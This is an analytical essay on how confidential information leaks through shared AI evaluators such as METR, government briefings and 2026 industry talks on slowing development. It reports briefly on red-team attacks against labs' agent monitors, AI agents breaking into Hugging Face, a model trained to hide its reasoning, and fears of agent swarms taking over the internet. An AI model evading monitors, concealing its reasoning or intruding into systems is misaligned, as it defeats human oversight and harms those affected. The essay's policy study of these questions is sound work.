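Suppose an evaluator visits Alder in March and learns that its testers allow 50 attempts per task. In April the evaluator visits Birch, sees that its testers allow one attempt, and asks why they don't try more. That is a sensible question for an evaluator, but asking it gives Birch part of Alder's method, and the evaluator might not remember where the idea came from.

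The precautions that METR (2026) described in February are meant to prevent small accidental disclosures. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even if everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR also warns staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, betting on forecasts with inside knowledge, and confirming that they *lack* access to a model. If people know that METR is testing a model from one of three companies, saying that staff lack access to two of the companies' models reveals the third. Staff may say that one company's model beat another's on a test, but they should avoid saying that no company is close to some ability, because a listener could take this as a hint about unreleased models.

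Test methods can carry information between labs too. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, according to METR's *Updates*. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An attack that worked at Anthropic would be an obvious one to try at OpenAI. Trying it would make OpenAI safer, but would also show OpenAI a weakness that Anthropic may not have fixed. METR has not said whether it reused any attacks. For tests of unreleased models, it makes a separate, secret copy of its code for each evaluation, which should keep one company's details out of the general toolkit.

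Published comparisons reveal little if all the models are already on sale. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported in 2024 that several of six frontier models could scheme, but any developer could have run similar tests. Comparisons that include unreleased models reveal more, even if the evaluator publishes only an average. Suppose a company called Alder is one of four in a study. If it scores 6 and the average is 10, it can work out that the other three average 11.3. If the study covered only two companies, Alder could calculate its competitor's exact score.

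Evaluators also hire from developers and lose staff to them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier worked at OpenAI. A confidentiality agreement still binds people who change jobs, but they can't forget which approaches failed at their last employer. They may also meet former colleagues socially. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges objects that this makes METR less independent. It also creates more opportunities for a careless remark.

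Finally, an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. In May 2026, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. Around the same time, METR accidentally put some sensitive model data in a database that outsiders could reach by exploiting a bug. An independent security researcher found the bug, and METR believes the hackers did not, but METR's mistake could have exposed secrets belonging to Anthropic or OpenAI.

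### The access agreements of 2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to staff's. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team such access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six researchers and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models.

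| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff; other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff can, using company laptops and office space | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who decides on publication | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor |
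| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architectures | Confidential information |
| Other terms | METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified | OpenAI can request a delay |

Anthropic's terms appear to give METR more freedom, though a lot depends on how OpenAI defines "confidential". For some facts, OpenAI's right to request a delay could be a better safeguard than redaction. A release date, for example, is harmless once the model is out, so the assessor could publish it later instead of removing it permanently. But if the assessor has found a serious flaw in a model that people are already using, a two-month delay could do real harm.

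METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may now know more about each company than the other does. The scope of its work at OpenAI limits what it could pass on to Anthropic. Its access at Anthropic is so broad that mainly its own discipline limits what it could pass on to OpenAI.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a fair criticism of METR as a regulator, though METR can still publish what it has seen. An evaluator that depends on a company's fees or goodwill also has a reason to accept redactions it ought to fight. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, but it does pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding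 would be better.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research tested how well redaction works. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

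They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. METR had begun the work two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

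The redactions probably prevented capability leakage, since OpenAI would have learned what to copy from evidence about what makes Anthropic's research faster. They could not prevent strategic leakage, because OpenAI can still compare the headline estimate with its own pace and conclude that it is ahead or behind. Some of this was baseline leakage, since Anthropic had already published its own estimate in August. There is no public evidence that any competitor sped up in response.

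Because of the redactions, nobody else could verify the finding. A committee of the British House of Commons asked about them, and Anthropic's Pip White replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White refuses to give the committee the full report or the missing information, accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and calls it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Verification matters here because METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

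Redaction has been less of a problem in other cases. METR also removed material from its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, but Sato, a METR employee, wrote that this did not affect the conclusions. In the four-company assessment of early 2026, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions it flagged. The difference probably depends on what the evaluator is assessing. An evaluator can usually explain why a model seems safe without describing how the company trained it, but evidence that a company is doing research faster largely consists of details about how it does that research.

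In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries about relying on evaluators' private judgement at all. Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". A financial auditor can withhold a client's records because other accountants know what the audit involved. AI evaluators are still working out their methods, and other researchers can't correct or improve on reasoning they haven't seen.

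### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, less than a week before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

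The researchers dispute this. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. He says "talking to METR" was his job, and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

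OpenAI did not give more specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell what information was involved, who received it, or whether METR learned anything it wasn't supposed to. The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to say, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people whose message it dislikes. No public evidence shows that either happened here.

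The three also wrote that they feared communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure which conversations could get them dismissed. But OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", and a company that can't rely on its staff to protect secrets may well decide to admit fewer evaluators.

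A confidentiality rule that protects a lab's secrets can also suppress safety warnings. Suppose one lab, Alder, forbids its staff to describe training methods to outsiders without a manager's approval. The rule keeps the methods from reaching another lab, Birch, through an evaluator they share. Then an engineer at Alder notices that a change in training has taught the model to hide its reasoning. She can't explain the problem to the evaluator without describing the change, and the manager who must approve is responsible for launching the model on time. She might annoy the manager by asking or lose her job by speaking without approval, so she says nothing, and the warning is lost without anyone breaking a rule.

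Anthropic's arrangement with METR partly avoids this by controlling what METR publishes instead of what employees tell it. An Anthropic engineer should be able to describe the whole problem, and the company can remove the training method from the report afterwards. But this requires more trust in METR, because it then has to keep the method secret.

### Evidence from banks, auditors and investors

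No one has measured how much information leaks through AI evaluators, but economists have studied other trades in which competitors share an adviser. John Asker and Alexander Ljungqvist (2010) examined how American companies choose investment banks to help them sell shares and bonds, work that teaches a bank a good deal about a company's plans. Companies tended to avoid banks that worked for their competitors, particularly in industries where one company's decisions strongly affect another's profits. Because the way banks specialise could also explain this pattern, Asker and Ljungqvist looked at bank mergers that left some competitors sharing a bank without having chosen to, and found that those companies became more likely to switch banks.

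Daniel Aobdia (2015) found a similar reluctance among companies choosing auditors. Competitors were less likely to share an auditor if they had more to lose from a leak. In both studies, companies' choices showed that they feared leaks, but didn't prove that banks or auditors leaked information.

*Exposed*, a study by Emily Pahnke and colleagues (2015), comes closer to measuring the damage. It traced every relationship over 22 years between venture capital investors and start-ups that made tools for minimally invasive surgery. Start-ups innovated less if one of their investors also backed a competitor, and the effect depended on how much opportunity and motive the investor had to leak. But the researchers could not observe what investors said. An investor with two competing companies may also give one of them less help, which would hurt it without any leak.

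The venture capital result is the most alarming of the three but applies least to METR. An investor owns part of the competing company and often sits on its board, so it profits if that company wins. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and METR has little to gain from helping one developer beat another. But METR may have as much opportunity to leak as an investor does, since its staff work inside the companies and examine their most advanced models.

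Auditors are a closer match, because they also read the confidential records of several competitors and publish a judgement. But auditors are subject to licensing rules and can be sued if they fail, while an AI evaluator is bound mainly by its contracts and reputation. Auditors also focus on finances, which are usually less useful to a competitor's engineers than training methods.

The banking result probably applies to evaluators too, but in a different form. A company that doesn't want to share a bank with a competitor can often find another, but very few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR. A developer that fears leaks is therefore more likely to give its evaluator less access or redact more of the report, as Anthropic did in November, than to change evaluators.

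### Safeguards that keep the evaluator useful

METR already separates its teams by letting only the researchers working on an evaluation see the unreleased model's answers, much as merging companies restrict access to their sensitive data. If a different group of evaluators works with each developer, nobody can accidentally repeat at OpenAI what they learned at Anthropic.

If an evaluator keeps its teams for different developers separate, nobody may notice when two developers have the same flaw, and spotting shared flaws is one of the main benefits of a shared evaluator. The Anthropic team could describe the flaw without the details of the model, ask Anthropic to approve the description, and pass it to the OpenAI team. This would work well for a weakness in monitoring software. It would be harder if the flaw came from a secret training method, because the description might reveal the method.

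A cooling-off period would deal more directly with what evaluators remember. METR could agree that anyone who has worked inside Anthropic won't work inside OpenAI for six months, by which time much of what they know about particular models would be out of date. Knowledge of methods stays useful for longer, but METR may not have enough experienced staff to leave them idle for a year. American law has a similar rule for auditors who change employers. An accounting firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top executives took part in its audit for that firm within the previous year. The rule is meant to keep auditors independent, but a similar wait for evaluators would also give confidential information time to go out of date.

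Such a wait is harder to impose on evaluators' staff who want to join a developer. As with DeepMind's board members, California courts would probably not enforce a ban, and if developers agreed not to hire from METR, they could violate antitrust law. It would be simpler for developers to keep recruits from METR off any project that involves another company's secrets for their first few months.

The parties should agree on publication rules before the evaluator finds anything, because a company is least likely to make concessions just after receiving bad news. They could set a release date that can be delayed only if both sides agree, and limit the length of any delay. The limit should be much shorter for reports about flaws that endanger current users than for reports that mention a future product.

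Redaction needs limits as well. METR's right to say whether its conclusions depend on missing evidence is valuable because it lets readers know how much they are taking on trust. In November it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An evaluator can also review the redactions themselves. In March METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether Anthropic's stated reasons justified them.

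That doesn't help when METR's own report contains the redactions, since readers still have to trust METR. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the redacted evidence and publish only whether it reaches the same conclusion. A few more people would know Anthropic's secrets, but the House of Commons committee wouldn't have to rely on METR alone for the finding.

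## Briefing and testing by governments

Governments also test frontier models before release, and unlike METR they can keep a model off the market. Developers give them early access to models, the results of in-house tests, and warnings about dangers. In return, governments tell developers what government testers found and pass on threat intelligence, such as the methods of a foreign group trying to steal a model. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this two-way sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after something has gone wrong.

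Confiding in a government can carry risks, even though a government doesn't sell a competing model as a rival company does. It deals with all the developers at once, and some of its agencies want AI for their own purposes, including espionage.

### How a classified briefing works

Governments classify information whose disclosure could damage national security. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes for the United States, learns that a foreign group can copy AI models through a flaw in the software that manages AI chips. The NSA wants to warn Alder, the fictional developer, without letting the group find out how the NSA learned this.

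The government first needs people at Alder who are allowed to hear the warning. An employee applying for a security clearance fills in a form about past addresses, debts, relatives and foreign contacts, which investigators then check. The process often takes months. Alder usually needs a clearance as a company too, and an agency or an existing contractor has to sponsor it. Foreign nationals, who make up a large share of AI researchers in the United States, generally can't get a clearance at all.

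Someone with a clearance can see a particular secret only if officials decide that they need it for their work, a rule known as need-to-know. Alder's head of security would probably qualify for this briefing, but a lobbyist with the same clearance would not.

If the person who needs a briefing has no clearance, an agency can sometimes arrange a one-time read-in, which gives access to that briefing only. The FBI did this for scores of bank executives in 2013, during a long series of attacks on banks' websites. The executives gathered at more than 40 FBI offices to watch a classified video conference about who was behind the attacks.

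People attending a briefing leave their phones outside a secure room, sign an agreement not to disclose what they hear, and normally take no notes home. The NSA can also write a summary without the classified details for staff who lack clearances. For example, the NSA might tell Alder's engineers to update the chip software by Friday, without mentioning the foreign group or how it found out about the group.

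Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their clearance, and with it any job that requires one. Some disclosures are also crimes. Revealing secrets about codes or intercepted communications, for example, carries up to ten years in prison.

### What classification does and doesn't protect

Classification works well against careless circulation. Nobody can accidentally forward a briefing that exists only in a secure room, and if it leaks, investigators have a short list of people who heard it. Classification also lets agencies share intelligence that they would otherwise withhold.

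It works less well against an honest person's memory. Suppose the briefing also mentions that a foreign laboratory made large gains by training on a certain kind of artificial data. A month later, a cleared engineer at Alder has to choose between five experiments, and one now looks more promising because the engineer can't forget what the NSA said. Alder could send only security staff with no say in research, though they might not understand a technical warning.

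Having few cleared staff also slows the response. If three people at Alder know why the chip software is dangerous and forty engineers have to replace it, the three must ask for an expensive shutdown without explaining why. A good summary solves this, but the NSA needs time to write and approve one, and the thieves may copy the model in the meantime.

Classification does little to protect a developer's commercial secrets. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and forbids them to classify anything in order to restrain competition. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without authorisation, but the maximum prison sentence is one year. An official who leaks the size of Alder's model therefore risks a much shorter prison sentence than one who leaks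 an intercepted message.

### Early access in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on access to frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order instructed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold set by the NSA. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government.

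The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government could see a model well over a month before the public does. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. It warns that the order puts a pre-release copy of a frontier model in federal hands. The order itself mentions only "access", and the risk of theft depends on what that means. Hackers who break into a government network might steal test results if officials use the model through an interface, or the model itself if officials hold its files.

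The order sets rules for access on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk, the danger that someone on the inside steals or leaks secrets. Information also flows back to developers. The NSA runs a classified benchmark of hacking ability and shares its assessments "as appropriate", and a clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models to pass it, but also makes a bad result harder for them to interpret.

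The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that they returned on 1 July. Officials had previously used export law against American companies that gave safety advice to China's rocket programme, but this time the product was on sale to the American public.

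OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models and showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it instead began on 26 June with a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. OpenAI accepted the limited release but said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

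An article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner wrote both this article and *The Many Open Questions*, so they represent one person's opinion, but later reporting supports it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several".

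This could make developers less candid, because a laboratory that expects officials to restrict its AI model has a reason to keep quiet. In Ding's model, a laboratory that fears pursuit by a rival has a similar reason. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days, a long time in this market. Nobody has shown that a developer withheld a warning for this reason, but such a decision would leave little public evidence.

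### The secret framework

The administration finalised the framework around the end of July but hadn't published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and then sued, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

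On 30 October the government told the nonprofit that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one was the seven-page framework itself, withheld under exemptions 1, 3 and 5, which cover classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents. Companies' trade secrets usually fall under exemption 4, so the government apparently isn't withholding the framework to protect what developers have told it.

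Officials may have good reason to keep the NSA's threshold secret, because foreign laboratories could learn from it what the NSA can measure. The case for keeping deadlines and confidentiality terms secret seems weaker. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that open-source developers were largely left out. Large developers can therefore plan their launches around the review, while smaller competitors have to guess its terms.

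Conner adds that it is unclear whether the framework prevents American developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters for Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested several American models before release. The institute is not a regulator and relies on developers' consent. In 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they aren't legally binding. According to its published approach, the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers can't game the tests, and publishes only some results, leaving out proprietary and security-related information. Developers can stop cooperating if they consider the institute careless, which gives it a strong incentive to keep secrets but also makes it harder for it to publish findings they dislike.

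### The cryptography disclosures

The largest known warning from AI developers to a government concerned encryption, which protects bank payments, messages and most other internet traffic. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in a useful amount of time. VandeHei reports that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told American officials that their models were making much faster progress on such problems than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The officials worked at the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the closest American equivalent of the British institute.

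Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, Google also paused, bringing its research to a near standstill in November, and Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied.

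The secret lasted until 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as reported by Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The three bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, and the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

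Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic made a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government, which the companies consulted on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement doesn't mention a pause, and cites a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

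Withholding the dates was a sensible way to limit strategic leakage, because neither company can tell from the statement which was first or how long the other took. But each company now knows that the other succeeded, and so does every foreign laboratory. As with the rumour about fluid equations, news that something is possible may be enough to make others look for it. Defenders need that news too, since few companies will replace their encryption without a reason. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

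The companies first used something like the confidential channel in Ding's model, but the NSA is an unusual defender because it also breaks codes. A weakness is more useful to a codebreaker while nobody else knows about it. There is no sign that the NSA delayed the warning for this reason, and it went public sooner than the companies had expected.

The conflict of interest is old. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard discovered a powerful method of attacking such systems. The NSA already knew about it, and after discussions with the agency, IBM kept it secret. Academics published the method, now called differential cryptanalysis, around 1990. IBM had made its own standard resistant to it, but while it was secret, other designers built ciphers that it could break.

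According to the Reuters story, the NSA is considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at any significant finding. Sam Altman has said the government is right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. The rules would reduce the number of people who could leak a discovery. They would also shut out researchers who can't get clearances and give one agency the most dangerous findings of several competing companies.

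### How secrets could reach a competitor

No public record shows a government passing one AI developer's secrets to another. The documented leaks of 2026 went to the press. OpenAI's announcement of the limited launch of GPT-5.6 confirmed media leaks, according to RANE, and anonymous sources revealed the NSA's requests and Google's pause. Competitors learned about release plans and research priorities from these leaks, but not about methods. The sources may have worked for the companies rather than the government. Leaks through the other routes are so far only a fear in AI, although governments have lost secrets through most of them in other fields.

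Information can also leak through other governments. Several countries with AI safety institutes formed an international network in 2024, and not all of them have the same commercial interests. France, for example, is home to the developer Mistral. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes sorting information into three groups before the British or American institute shares it with the network. The grouping depends on whether the material includes proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security.

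| Thurnherr's group | Examples | What the institutes should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Detailed evaluation methods, capability forecasts, pre-release test results once the model is out | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Pre-release test results before the model is out, access to the model, reports of cyberattacks on developers, training secrets | Don't share with the network by default, but perhaps with a close ally |

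The same test result moves from the last group to the middle one when the developer releases the model, because it has lost much of its competitive value by then. But by then it is also too late for a foreign institute to warn anyone before the release. Detailed evaluation methods are hard to assign to a group for the same reason that Alder's 50 attempts per task were hard to redact. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that her framework will need frequent changes.

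Officials and advisers can also have financial interests in a competitor. In 2023 Britain appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became its AI institute. He had a stake in Anthropic, and he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build models like Anthropic's. In early 2025 Elon Musk worked for the White House while he owned xAI, a frontier developer. There is no public evidence that he used that position to see competitors' test results. The Center for American Progress raises a related but hypothetical worry, that a president could block one company's model and approve a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

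Contractors further increase the number of people with access. Edward Snowden worked for a contractor when he copied a large number of NSA documents in 2013. He gave them to journalists, but someone with similar access could sell a model's secrets to a competitor. A more ordinary risk is that the trusted partners in the June order could include large technology companies, as Anthropic's own Mythos partners did. The government may then be helping to choose which of a developer's competitors see its model early.

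Competitors can also request government records. Businesses make a large share of requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and the law professor Margaret Kwoka found that they accounted for about three quarters of those to the Food and Drug Administration. The exemption for trade secrets, which a 2019 Supreme Court decision broadened, usually protects companies, but officials make mistakes. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency accidentally released Monsanto's confidential formula for the weedkiller Roundup in response to a request. Since 1987 agencies have generally had to notify a company before releasing its confidential information, so that it can object.

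Hackers have repeatedly broken into the agencies that would hold such secrets. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of about 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for clearances. In 2023 Chinese hackers read emails of the commerce secretary, whose department later housed the American AI institute. Neither theft is known to have exposed a frontier model. But because government networks are such attractive targets, developers have good reason to let officials use a model remotely instead of giving them the files.

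### Pesticide data and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

A regulator can also help a competitor without revealing anything. Before selling a pesticide in the United States, a company has to register it with the EPA and supply studies of its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such studies, and the law let the EPA rely on them when a competitor applied to register a similar product. The competitor could cite Monsanto's data without reading it, and save the years and millions of dollars its own studies would have taken.

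Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without compensation. It also objected to rules that let the EPA disclose some of the company's data to the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property under the Constitution, but decided that Monsanto's rights depended on the law in force when it submitted each study. Before October 1972 the law contained no definite guarantee, so Monsanto couldn't reasonably expect the EPA to keep its data from benefiting others. From then until September 1978, the law guaranteed that the EPA wouldn't disclose trade secrets or use them for a competitor without permission. If the EPA did so anyway, Monsanto could claim compensation. After September 1978 the law specified how the EPA would use companies' data, and the Court held that companies accepted those terms by submitting data.

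Congress had written a remedy into the 1978 law. A company that registers a new active ingredient has exclusive use of its data for ten years, during which competitors need its permission to cite the studies. Competitors can cite other data without permission, but for 15 years after the data was submitted, they must offer to pay for it. If the two companies can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets one. In an early case, arbitrators awarded Stauffer Chemical half of its testing costs plus a royalty on some of its competitor's sales, so the price can reflect the value of entering the market sooner as well as the cost of the tests.

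AI developers could face the same problem if governments start to require evidence of safety before a release. Suppose Alder spends six months proving that a new safeguard stops people from using its model to make biological weapons. Birch installs the same safeguard and asks the government to accept Alder's evidence. Birch can launch months earlier than if it had done the work itself, even though no official has told it anything secret.

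Ten years of exclusive use would be far too long for AI, where a model can be out of date within months. Even a short period might lead Birch to launch with a worse safeguard or waste months repeating Alder's tests. Compensation would work better, because Birch could use the evidence at once and pay part of the cost of producing it, and Alder would have less reason to regret doing the work first. Urgent warnings, such as a jailbreak that works on both models, should be exempt from any waiting period.

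The Court's reasoning also makes the exact terms of early access important. The June order provides for the protection of intellectual property, but under its final section it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that wants a firmer guarantee would have to find it in a contract, another law or the framework that the administration refuses to publish.

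## The 2026 talks on slowing development together

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI spoke in favour of slowing AI development together. To negotiate a slowdown, developers would have to discuss their training schedules and release dates, because they would be agreeing to change them. They can usually leave these out when they exchange jailbreaks, test results or warnings. A slowdown therefore requires developers to share more strategic information than any other kind of safety coordination, and carries the greatest risk of breaking antitrust law.

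### From an essay to a standards authority

The idea had support inside the companies before their leaders took it up. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools needed to "pace the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes the phrase to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are built.

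Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed the idea on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research without halting training.

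Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

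Sam Altman replied on 14 September that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared.

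The companies haven't published what they told one another, so outsiders can't tell whether anything leaked. Lehane spoke of "safety", which could mean shared tests and incident reports without any agreement about the speed of development.

The only concrete plan to emerge is for a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The plan grew out of Demis Hassabis's proposal for an industry watchdog, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can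 fine them or expel them from the business.

FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that approves its rules and hears appeals. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but they decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order that would have provided it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

This makes the authority legally weaker than the body it is modeled on. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had told its members to cut their direct wires to two Texas dealers and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court held that this violated antitrust law, in part because the federal regulator had no power to review the decision. An auditor or small AI company that the new authority refused to certify could make a similar antitrust argument if customers relied on the authority's certificates.

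The federal government may yet get involved again in some form. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" on 14 September, but on 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House then set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. Its head, the intelligence chief Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulator, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

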